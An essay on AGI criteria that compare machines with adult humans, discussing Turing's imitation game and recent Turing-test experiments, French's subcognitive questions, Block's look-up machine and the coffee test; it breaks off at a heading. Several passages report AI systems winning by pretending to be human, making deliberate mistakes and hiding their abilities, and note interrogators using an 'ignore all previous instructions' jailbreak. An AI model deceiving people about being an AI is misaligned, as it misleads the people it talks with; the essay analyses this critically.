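# Should artificial general intelligence have to behave like an adult human?

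## What a criterion for general intelligence has to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that is competent at many kinds of task, unlike a chess program, which does one thing. Nobody has settled how broad the competence must be or whose competence to compare it with. When it released its model Astra in September 2026, OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Musser noted in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI had arrived years before by some older definitions. By others, AI systems still lacked essential faculties.

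Researchers have proposed many criteria, or conditions that a system must meet to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Many of these criteria compare the system with people, usually adults, and require it to talk, learn, remember, work or move about as an adult does. Whether this requirement is sensible depends on what the criterion is for and how it can go wrong.

### Where the term came from

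Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and could take the place of people in nearly any industrial or military operation, from running a mine to planning a battle. He did not require them to copy the brain, be conscious, or have any competence the job did not need.

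The phrase spread by another route. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities and thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for suggestions "in 2002 or so", and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001. Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

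The book defined AGI as systems that have some self-understanding and self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created. This definition does not mention people, whereas Gubrud's measures AGI against the human brain. So the disagreement over whether AGI needs a human comparator, meaning a person or group to measure the system against, is as old as the term.

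### Why no definition has won

The word "general" is part of the problem. Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people, because abilities trade off against each other. The flexibility that lets young children learn fast, for example, also makes them poor long-term planners. If she is right, no test can measure general intelligence as a single quantity. A test could still measure breadth (how many kinds of task a system can do) and depth (how well it does each). A system can easily have much of one and little of the other. Musser contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, the text-predicting programs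 behind today's chatbots, which were barely articulate but general.

The meaning of AGI has also changed. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the term began as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov, and as a call to return to building broadly capable, humanlike machines. When it became obvious that robots would keep struggling to handle objects, common definitions dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later anything a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

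Meanwhile, the companies building these systems wrote their own definitions. Google's, quoted in *Pathways to AGI* (2026), is AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a definition by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, under which a system must perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. A system could meet Google's definition and fall far short of Suleyman and Bhaskar's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to such differences in definition.

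Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested one claim against six accounts of AGI. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, it held only under the account based on task performance. It did not hold under the accounts based on graded levels of capability, psychological test profiles or the efficiency of learning new skills. The account based on replacing human labour could not be applied without data on labour substitution, and the sixth does not allow yes-or-no verdicts. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the result is closer to an illustration than a measurement. Still, it suggests that better evidence about the machines would not end the argument by itself.

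People can judge a criterion for general intelligence without agreeing on what "intelligence" means. A working definition prescribes a use of the word for some purpose, and one definition can serve that purpose better than another. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2019) asks that a working definition stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible.

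### The parts of a criterion

Aguilera Briones points out that the criterion "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, at which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. It also lacks a way to combine results across tasks, so its pass mark is incomplete too. Burnell and colleagues' proposal is a useful illustration because it addresses each of these points.

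The choice of human comparator matters because the median adult, the domain expert and the whole human population set quite different thresholds. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the well-educated adult; Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects more radically that people vary so much in culture, schooling and access to tools that "human-level" cannot define anything. This variation seems to show only that a criterion should specify which people are the comparator, and a human baseline (a named sample with measured scores) does so. But a baseline cannot resolve the other half of the objection, that there is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare people.

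A criterion is probably easiest to bend in the choice of tasks. If the party making the claim also picks the tasks, it can pick ones its system does well. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out that even an honest list is never complete, and that a very large collection of narrow abilities could come close to satisfying it without amounting to general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues respond with tests of ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, each covered by several tasks in different formats. They would keep the test items private, because a system that has seen the answers in training shows little by repeating them. Tasks borrowed from human exams are a further worry because, as Mitchell told Scientific American, a machine may not be able to do what a person with the same score can do.

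The pass mark is how well a system must perform to count as generally intelligent. It could require beating the median person in the sample or, much harder, reaching the 99th percentile. Burnell and colleagues describe both without choosing either as the pass mark for AGI. The mark should be set before the results come in, because otherwise someone disappointed by them could move it.

The rule for combining results matters because current systems are far above human level in some abilities and far below it in others. Suppose a system stands at the 99th percentile on nine faculties and at the 5th on memory. Its average is close to the 90th percentile, so it would easily pass a rule that averages, but it would fail a rule that requires at least the median on every faculty. The second rule seems more natural for general intelligence, since averaging lets brilliance at algebra make up for an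 inability to remember yesterday. But many people would fail it too. About half of the sample falls below the median on any one faculty, and more than half must fall below it on at least one of the ten, unless the same people are in the top half on all of them.

Finally, a criterion has to set the test conditions: the time allowed, the number of attempts, access to tools, and the harness, which is the software around a model during a test. Burnell and colleagues observe that a history quiz no longer measures a system's memory if the system may search the internet. But removing the tools would mean testing something that nobody uses, and the system's parts may not be separable anyway. They prefer to test the whole system and give the human participants the same tools. This makes the comparison fair, but testers still have to decide which tools to allow in each test.

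### Ability, human-likeness and inner workings

A criterion for "human-level" intelligence can test ability, human-likeness (resemblance to people in manner, motives or way of thinking) or inner workings. For example, if a machine has to multiply two seven-digit numbers, a test of ability requires the right product. A test of human-likeness requires the machine to answer as a person would, slowly and with occasional mistakes. A test of inner workings requires it to hold and carry digits in something like human working memory.

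Wang states the distinction formally. Describe any agent by three sequences: its percepts P (what comes in), its internal states S, and its actions A (what goes out). Let C be the computer and H the human. Then:

- Likeness in structure requires all three to match: P(C) ≈ P(H), S(C) ≈ S(H) and A(C) ≈ A(H).
- Likeness in behaviour requires P(C) ≈ P(H) and A(C) ≈ A(H) over the whole stream, and leaves S free.
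- Likeness in capability requires only that for some problem p and solution a, the computer's pair is similar to a human's pair.

The demands get weaker going down the list. A machine that meets the structural condition automatically meets the other two, but a machine that solves the problem may meet neither of the others. Wang compares this to flight, where "to fly" and "to fly as a bird" are both reasonable engineering goals, but anyone who confuses them will reject good aircraft.

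Most recent proposals are meant to test only ability. Burnell and colleagues judge what a system accomplishes and ignore how. For reading, they require only that the system understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on the page. It doesn't matter that people take in text through their eyes or fingertips, while language models receive it directly as encoded symbols. Google DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI" paper also defined AGI by capabilities instead of processes. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), it did so partly because researchers have little insight into the mechanisms of many AI systems, and it allowed that definitions involving processes might become usable later.

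An old argument for caring about the mechanism comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined Blockhead, a creature that looks human but runs on a gigantic look-up table, with a stored response to every input it could ever meet. Blockhead always responds correctly, yet Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster. If he is right, no test of outward behaviour can logically guarantee intelligence. Nobody will build Blockhead, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* cites a calculation that a table covering just 50 conversational exchanges would need about 10 to the power 22,278 entries, far more than the observable universe could hold. But there may be easier ways to fake competence, such as memorising the answers to a public test.

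### Bars too high and too low

A necessary condition is one that every member of a class meets, so lacking it rules a candidate out. A sufficient condition is one that only members meet, so having it rules a candidate in. Some conditions are both, such as the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, where a Cockney is by tradition anyone born within the sound of Bow Bells, and only such a person. Many useful tests are only one of the two. Winning an Olympic marathon is sufficient to show that someone can run ten kilometres, but it is not necessary. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing thought of his imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, in the same way. Success was enough to show thinking, but failure did not show its absence.

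Whether an objection to a criterion is fair depends on what its proponent claims for it. Critics of the imitation game say that an intelligent alien might fail because it does not share our way of life or will not play games of pretence. This is a good objection to the claim that passing is necessary for intelligence but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, not to the claim that passing is sufficient. The Blockhead thought experiment, in which an unintelligent machine passes by looking up stored replies, is an objection only to the claim that passing is sufficient.

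The alien's failure is a false rejection, which means the criterion is too strict and a generally intelligent system fails it. If Block is right about Blockhead, its success is a false acceptance, where the criterion is too lenient and a system without general intelligence passes. Raising the pass mark usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Some criteria are too strict and too lenient at once. An exam in French poetry would fail a general intelligence that had never learned French and pass a narrow program that knew nothing else. Changing the pass mark would not fix this, because the exam tests the wrong tasks.

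Whether false acceptances or false rejections are worse depends on how the criterion is used. If a pass triggers safety precautions, Aguilera Briones argues, it is rational to tolerate some false acceptances in order to act early. A criterion used to declare publicly that AGI has arrived must allow fewer of them, because contracts and regulations depend on the declaration.

### A worked example with invented numbers

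Real tests seldom meet the strict definition of either a necessary or a sufficient condition. They shift the odds, and how far they shift them depends on the two error rates. The following figures are invented for illustration and describe no actual test. Suppose that, before testing, the chance that a system is general is 20%. General systems pass the test 50% of the time, and other systems pass it 10% of the time. Among 1,000 such systems one would expect:

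| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Not general | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Of the 180 systems that pass, 100 are general. Of the 820 that fail, 100 are general as well. So:

P(general, given a pass) = 100 / 180 ≈ 56%

P(general, given a failure) = 100 / 820 ≈ 12%

A pass raises the probability that a system is general from 20% to 56%, while a failure lowers it only to 12%. A pass changes the probability more because general systems pass five times as often as others (50% against 10%), while the others fail only 1.8 times as often as general systems (90% against 50%).

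Changing the rates changes which result is informative. If general systems passed 95% of the time and nothing else changed, a failure would lower the probability that a system is general to about 1%, nearly ruling it out. If instead the other systems passed 40% of the time, a pass would raise the probability only to about 24%. Necessary and sufficient conditions are the limiting cases. Passing is necessary when every general system passes, so a failure lowers the probability to zero. It is sufficient when no other system passes, so a pass raises the probability to 100%.

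With the original figures, a second pass would raise the probability from 56% to 86% if the two results were independent. The increase will often be smaller, since a trick that beats a test once tends to beat it again. This is one reason to vary the conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in conversation tests, many long sessions against a variety of skilled participants count for much more than one short session with novices.

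The weakest part of any such calculation is the source of its rates. Measuring how often general systems fail a test requires some systems that everybody accepts as general, and adult humans are about the only candidates. Wang would reject any definition of intelligence that could not apply to a normal person, so trying a test on adults is a reasonable check. But this gives the false-rejection rate only for adults, and a test that passes every adult could still reject every general system unlike them.

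## Turing's imitation game

Alan Turing proposed the best-known test that compares a machine with people, and one of the oldest, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He began with the question "Can machines think?" Settling it by how people normally use the words "machine" and "think" would amount to an opinion poll, which he found absurd, so he quickly replaced the question with one about a party game.

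### The rules of the game

The game is played by a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C), who sits in another room and knows the other two only as X and Y. C sends them typed questions and has to work out which is the woman. A tries to make C choose wrongly. B tries to help C, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Turing then replaces A with a machine and asks whether C will choose wrongly as often as before. He substitutes this question for "Can machines think?"

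Taken literally, Turing's description has the machine compete with a woman at seeming to be a woman. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford read the game this way and pointed out that the interrogator, C, would then be looking for differences between women and men and would not suspect that one player was a machine. But later in his own paper Turing gives the woman's part, B, to a man, and most people now play a simpler version, in which a machine and a person each try to convince C that they are the human.

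The players type so that only their intellectual capacities count. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. C may otherwise ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample dialogue, C asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the player declines), sets a chess problem, and asks the player to add 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds the player answers 105621 instead of the correct 105721. Turing does not comment on the error, but he says later that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

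### Did Turing offer only a sufficient condition?

Turing saw that the game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a computer would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would expose him at once. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but lose because it is unlike anything a person does. Turing calls this objection very strong, and replies only that it need not trouble us if somebody builds a machine that plays the game well.

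The reply makes sense only if winning is sufficient but not necessary for thinking, so that losing leaves open whether a machine thinks in its own way. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reads the passage the same way. He quotes a 1952 radio broadcast in which Turing said that asking whether a machine can pass is not the same as asking whether machines think, but "near enough for our present purposes". Turing's talk of replacing one question with the other suggests the opposite reading, since a replacement ought to cover failures as well as successes. But he does not seem to treat losing as proof that a machine cannot think.

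It is less clear whether Turing thought that success in the game guarantees intelligence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he claimed only that success gives good grounds for supposing that a machine has intelligence of the human kind. That claim allows for occasional exceptions, in which a machine succeeds without having such intelligence.

The pass mark is vague as well. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. People have sometimes treated this as the pass mark. In 2014, for example, some claimed that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed because it fooled 33% of the judges in one competition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the trial was very small, and that Turing was making a forecast, so the five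 minutes and the percentage can both be adjusted. A less arbitrary mark follows from the game itself. The machine should win about half the time, as it would if C could only guess.

### The three-party experiment

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, used that mark in a 2025 experiment. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and, as a replication, 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as a human witness. The interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with two witnesses at once, a person and an AI system. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the person. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

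Many earlier experiments used a single witness, whom the interrogator had to judge human or machine. An interrogator inclined to call every witness human would pass most machines in that format. With two witnesses, the interrogator has to choose which one is human, so every game compares the machine directly with a real person.

Jones and Bergen tested four systems. GPT-4.5 (from OpenAI) and LLaMa-3.1-405B (from Meta) were recent large language models. GPT-4o was an older OpenAI model, and ELIZA is a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each played under two sets of instructions. The shorter set told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and added some background, such as recent news and the instructions the human players had received. The longer set also gave it a persona, that of an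 introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human:

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
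| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Both models passed with the persona, meaning that interrogators did not identify the real person significantly more often than chance. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four. Without the persona, neither model passed with the undergraduates, and the Prolific results were too close to chance to show whether either model passed. With a lower pass mark of fooling 30% of interrogators, GPT-4.5 would have passed without the persona, and ELIZA would have come close among the Prolific participants.

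Thirty years earlier, Hayes and Ford had raised a statistical difficulty with any experiment of this kind. A machine passes when the experimenter fails to detect a difference, and inattentive judges will fail to detect anything. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly to check for this. Interrogators identified it as a machine about three times in four, so they were not just guessing. Guessing would produce a rate near 50%, so it could not explain GPT-4.5's 73% either.

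### What the persona changed

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%. It told the model how to come across, but did not improve its mathematics or memory. If the game mainly measured ability, the rate should have moved much less. The bottom of the table also suggests that the game mainly measures something else. GPT-4o and ELIZA had about the same win rates, although GPT-4o could write working computer code and ELIZA could do little more than rephrase what people typed.

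So losing this game is weak evidence about ability. Winning is better evidence, because keeping up a character under questioning is a skill, and ELIZA could not have done it whatever its instructions. Jones and Bergen also argue that a machine cannot win through simple tricks alone, since it has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. This is probably too generous, because the interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Of the reasons they gave, a witness's not knowing something was among those most often associated with a correct verdict. Interrogators now take wide knowledge as a sign of a machine, although Turing expected them to look for it in a person.

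Jones and Bergen suggest that the game is best understood as a test of human-likeness, or more exactly of how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person. This would explain how a machine can beat real people at it. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as the model if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

The persona result may also show a narrow gap in ability. A person wrote the persona for the models, and in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

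### Later replications

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with conversations of exactly fifteen minutes. The 205 new participants, all from Prolific, played 396 games and exchanged nearly three times as many messages per game. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, using the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. The extra time did not help people spot the language models.

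Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finland because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Their preregistered prediction was wrong. ChatGPT 5.2 played 36 games against Finnish speakers. The games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

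Segersven and Henttonen score the verdicts by subtracting wrong ones from right ones and dividing by the total, which gives (17 − 16) / 36 ≈ 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the sample is small, the standard error is about 0.16, and the true score could plausibly be as high as 0.35, or roughly two right verdicts for every wrong one. The result is good evidence that the judges found the task hard, but weaker evidence that they could not do it at all. Segersven and Henttonen also mention that some other versions of the test have had different results.

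In their most interesting change, they gave the model the same description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write its own persona, instead of writing one for it. They added only a rule that its answers should be about as long as the human's. A newer model apparently didn't need to be told how to seem human, so the gap Bergen described may already have closed.

### Traces of a human life

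French (1990) makes the classic argument that the Turing test sets the bar too high, in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*. He accepts that anything able to pass would be intelligent, but argues that only something that had lived a human life could pass. He imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot agree on what flight is, so they decide to certify any machine that they cannot tell from a seagull on a radar screen. Their test correctly rejects bullets and soap bubbles, but it also rejects helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds.

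French's equivalent of the radar screen is the subcognitive question, one whose answer depends on unconscious associations. The day before the game, the interrogator puts 50 to 100 such questions to a sample of ordinary people. She then asks both players the same questions and picks as the human whichever of them comes closer to the average answers. She might ask them to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. Most English speakers would find the first awful and the second rather sweet, because "Flugly" reminds them of "snugly" and "cuddly". Or she might ask how good dry leaves are as hiding places, which anyone who has played in a pile of them can answer.

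French does not think that intelligence requires these particular associations. A being just like us but with eyes on its knees would have different ones, because it would have crawled and cycled all its life with its eyes there, and its answers would give it away in the game. He also does not think that a rule could exclude such questions, because a fair test of intelligence would have to cover analogies and categorization, and people's answers to questions about those draw on the same associations. *Peeking behind the screen*, whose title is a phrase from French's article, repeats the verdict that the standard test is "too hard and too anthropocentric" and concludes that harder versions, in which the machine's body must also match a person's, are unnecessary.

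One reply, as with the intelligent alien, is that Turing did not offer a necessary condition for intelligence. French can grant this, and his islanders themselves say that failing the seagull test proves nothing. But then the test is of little use for finding out whether a particular machine is generally intelligent. If intelligent machines unlike us almost never pass, nearly every result we see will be a failure, and we can learn almost nothing about them from a failure.

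A different reply is that French was wrong about what machines could do. He thought a computer would need to fall off bicycles and taste strawberries before it could answer as people do. But text contains many of the associations that people form through such experiences. Even a simple program that looked up word statistics in a search engine's index could suitably answer some of his sample questions. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to spot a machine, perhaps because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces.

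This counts against French's forecast, although nobody in these experiments used his method of polling people first, which might still work. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. French's main point does not depend on the forecast. If language models pass because they have learned human associations from text, they pass because of something that, on his account, general intelligence does not need.

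### Hiding what the machine can do

French's machine fails because it lacks something human, but Hayes and Ford worry about a machine that has talents people lack. To win, it must hide those talents and lie about what it is. Hayes and Ford say the test leads researchers to build "an artificial con artist". Their example is a program that won the Loebner competition, an annual contest based on the Turing test. It sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. At the same competition, some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-informed paragraphs.

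Hayes and Ford compare imitating humans to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. For centuries, people who wanted to fly copied birds, which was reasonable while nobody knew which features mattered, but progress came when engineers worked directly on lift and stability. They also observe that humans can fail the game. The judge must call one of the two players a machine, so about half of all humans would lose if they played each other. In the later experiment, human witnesses lost to GPT-4.5 with its persona 73% of the time.

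In Turing's defence, faking weakness well takes some intelligence. A machine that gets sums wrong must get them wrong in the way a person would, and Turing expected a malfunctioning machine to give itself away by making the wrong sort of mistake. This supports the claim that machines that win the game are intelligent, but an able machine can still lose by refusing to pretend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions machines that refuse on moral grounds to lie, which the question "Are you a machine?" would expose at once. The problem is no longer hypothetical. Jones and Bergen note that a language model given no instructions would fail by admitting that it is an AI.

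### The stored conversation

The arguments that the bar is too low start from Blockhead, the imaginary machine that answers from a giant table. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block explains how to build a version that only types. Its programmers list every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour, a huge but finite number. They keep the strings that read as conversations in which one party always responds sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds a string that begins with A, B and C, and types its fourth sentence. It can continue like this for the full hour, whatever the judge asks.

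Block argues that all the intelligence the machine shows belongs to its programmers. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. The man seems brilliant but is only a messenger. In Block's view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about.

Defenders of the test usually reply that such a table is too big to exist. McDermott reports a version of this reply by Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing's claim had to be true only in the actual world, so an impossible machine is not a counterexample. If Turing meant only that passing is good evidence of thinking, the reply seems right. LLaMa-3.1-405B contains about 405 billion adjustable numbers, far too few to store the table, so it cannot be producing its replies the way Blockhead does.

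McDermott thinks that Block has not shown even the imaginary machine to be unintelligent. Suppose that scientists write a program that models a human mind. An automatic procedure could then work out in advance everything the program would say in every possible hour-long conversation, and store the results in a table. No programmer thought up the replies, so nobody can credit the programmers with the intelligence in them. The table is just a faster form of the original program, and McDermott sees no reason to deny it whatever mental states the original had. The argument is ingenious, but I doubt it will persuade many people who share Block's intuition, since they can say that the thinking took place while the procedure was filling in the table. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block in a different way, claiming that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes,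 shows it to be unintelligent.

### Judges who are easily fooled

A more practical worry is that real people are bad judges. Block points to ELIZA, which mostly worked by spotting keywords. If someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. The secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block thinks it silly to let whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible people are. Hayes and Ford add that a pass could always mean either that the machine is intelligent or that the judge did not know what to ask. To tell which, one would need to know which questions reveal intelligence, and the game was supposed to make that unnecessary.

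The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that fooling ordinary observers outside the game does not count as passing. An interrogator in the game knows that one of the two players is a machine and tries to identify it, and the machine has to survive many such interrogations. The reply works well for the example of ELIZA, which won only 23% of its five-minute games across the two groups of participants. Several interrogators chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, so some of those wins had little to do with gullibility.

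It works less well against current models. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few of them did either. Neither knowing about language models nor using chatbots often made interrogators more accurate. In Segersven and Henttonen's experiment, half of the judges first looked at the style of the language. Judgements based on style were wrong more often than right, largely because judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. Judges who looked for known weaknesses of language models did better.

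The topics matter as much as the judges' skill. Turing expected the questions to cover almost every field of human endeavour, and passing would be a sign of general intelligence because of this breadth. A few minutes of small talk cover very little of that range, so a model that could not carry out a long plan or learn a new skill could win every game without anyone noticing these limitations.

### Two hours with expert judges

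Forecasters have made the test harder by changing its conditions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a question on when an AI will first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. "Long" means at least two hours of uninterrupted conversation. "Informed" means that the judges and the people competing against the machine have an expert's understanding of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means that the judges make a real effort to unmask the machine. The machine passes if the judges "are unable to reliably unmask" it, according to the rules as reproduced on Mantic, another forecasting site.

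Another Metaculus question, about when general AI will arrive, includes a similar test as one of several conditions. As Longterm Wiki reproduces it, the conversation again lasts two hours, and the players can also send images and audio. The judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the human players. A single demonstration is enough if the site's administrators consider it well designed.

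A single demonstration is weak evidence. If ten judges each have a 70% chance of identifying the machine, there is still about a 15% chance that no more than five will do so, which would make the machine look indistinguishable from a person. A developer that could try several times and publish its best result would be much more likely to get this outcome. A rule that fixed the number of judges and counted every attempt would address this.

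No system appears to have passed the long version, and no published experiment seems to have tested a current system on it. Jones and Bergen leave hour-long tests and expert judges to future work. Some of the Finnish games came close in length, but the judges were ordinary volunteers who typically asked about five questions each. Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) estimate May 2029 for the first pass. Nobody knows how a model from late 2026 would do, but a pass would not be very surprising.

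The stricter conditions should reduce false acceptances, because experts are harder to fool and two hours leave time to move beyond small talk and test reasoning, memory and performance on unfamiliar problems. But false rejections would probably become more common. According to Metaculus's notes on a question of this type, reproduced in Mantic's *AGI When?*, a machine would need wide knowledge, common sense, reasoning at least as good as a person's and "a high level of skill at deception". Of these, only deception has no obvious place in a definition of general intelligence. Expert judges would also know which requests commercial models refuse, and could use French's rating questions. They could then identify a machine by its refusals or odd associations, even if it reasoned better than they did.

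## Tests set in a kitchen, a university and a workplace

A typed conversation doesn't test most of what adults do all day. Three other proposed tests use tasks from ordinary life: making coffee in an unfamiliar home, earning a university degree, and doing the jobs people are paid for. *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, listed them in that order by increasing apparent difficulty, with a version of the imitation game ranked easiest.

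Making coffee has turned out to be harder for machines than it looked. Language models can now answer university exam questions and do some paid office work, but nobody appears to have published a successful run of the coffee test. Scientific American calls this pattern Moravec's paradox, meaning that tasks people find easy tend to be hard for machines, and the reverse. For example, computers did complicated mathematics long before any robot could fold laundry.

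### Coffee in a stranger's house

Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, was making a prediction rather than proposing a test when he said in a 2007 interview that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee" (quoted in Charcoal Design's blog post *An Unachievable Goal?*, 2007). His reason was that a person needs 10 or 20 years of life to learn to walk to a house, get through the door, take a wrong turn, go back, find the kitchen and recognise what might be a coffee machine. He thought that nobody could program all this, so a machine would have to learn it too.

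The blog post replies that Wozniak confuses learning with problem-solving. People don't need 20 years to find the kitchen at a new friend's house; they spend those years mostly learning to walk and other basic skills. Engineers can build those skills into a robot, much as Deep Blue's programmers did the learning that let it beat Kasparov. Wozniak seems to have become less sure that the task was impossible. Assembly Magazine, a manufacturing trade journal, reported that he had challenged inventors to build a robot that could brew a perfect cup of coffee in his house.

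In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) turned the prediction into a test with rules. The testers place a robot at the front door of a typical house or apartment. It has to ring or knock, explain itself to the householder, enter when invited, find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. The robot may ask questions, and will have to, but nobody may help it physically. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's builders and no special knowledge of robotics.

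Robots of the time fell short on vision, speech and handling objects, but Adams and colleagues cared most about the combination of these skills. In an ordinary robotics problem, somebody has set up the scene and defined the task. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot "has to find the problems as well as to solve them". Adams and colleagues estimate that a typical 10-year-old could make coffee in the vast majority of homes after a week of instruction and practice.

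The rules don't set a pass mark, but that estimate suggests one. A robot might make one good cup by luck, or because the kitchen resembles those in its training. A robot that succeeded in, say, 45 of 50 randomly chosen homes would be about as good as the 10-year-old.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, demonstrated parts of the task separately in 2025. Robots running its π0.5 model tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, and a robot running a later model made espresso drinks for hours on a professional machine. Neither demonstration required the robot to explain to a stranger at the door why it was there or to find out how they wanted their coffee.

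Adams and colleagues thought it would be extremely difficult to cheat by building a robot that could pass without general intelligence. They argued that a builder could load a database of every coffee maker ever sold, but not the hand movements for every combination of machine, cupboard and worktop, so the only economical approach would be a robot that can learn any similar chore. This seems too confident. MIRI's post says that in the 1960s its author might well have taken a good self-driving car as a sign that AGI had arrived, and Google later built one partly by mapping almost every road in advance. A company that hopes to sell millions of household robots could likewise afford to record many kitchens. Besides, even a robot that could learn every domestic chore might be useless outside the home.

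The test can also fail a system that understands what to do. If a robot drops the jug, the result does not show whether its hands or its understanding were at fault. To find out, someone could run the test again with the machine watching through a camera and telling a person where to put her hands. A current language model might do quite well at this version, but it cannot take the original test because it has no arms.

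### A degree for a robot

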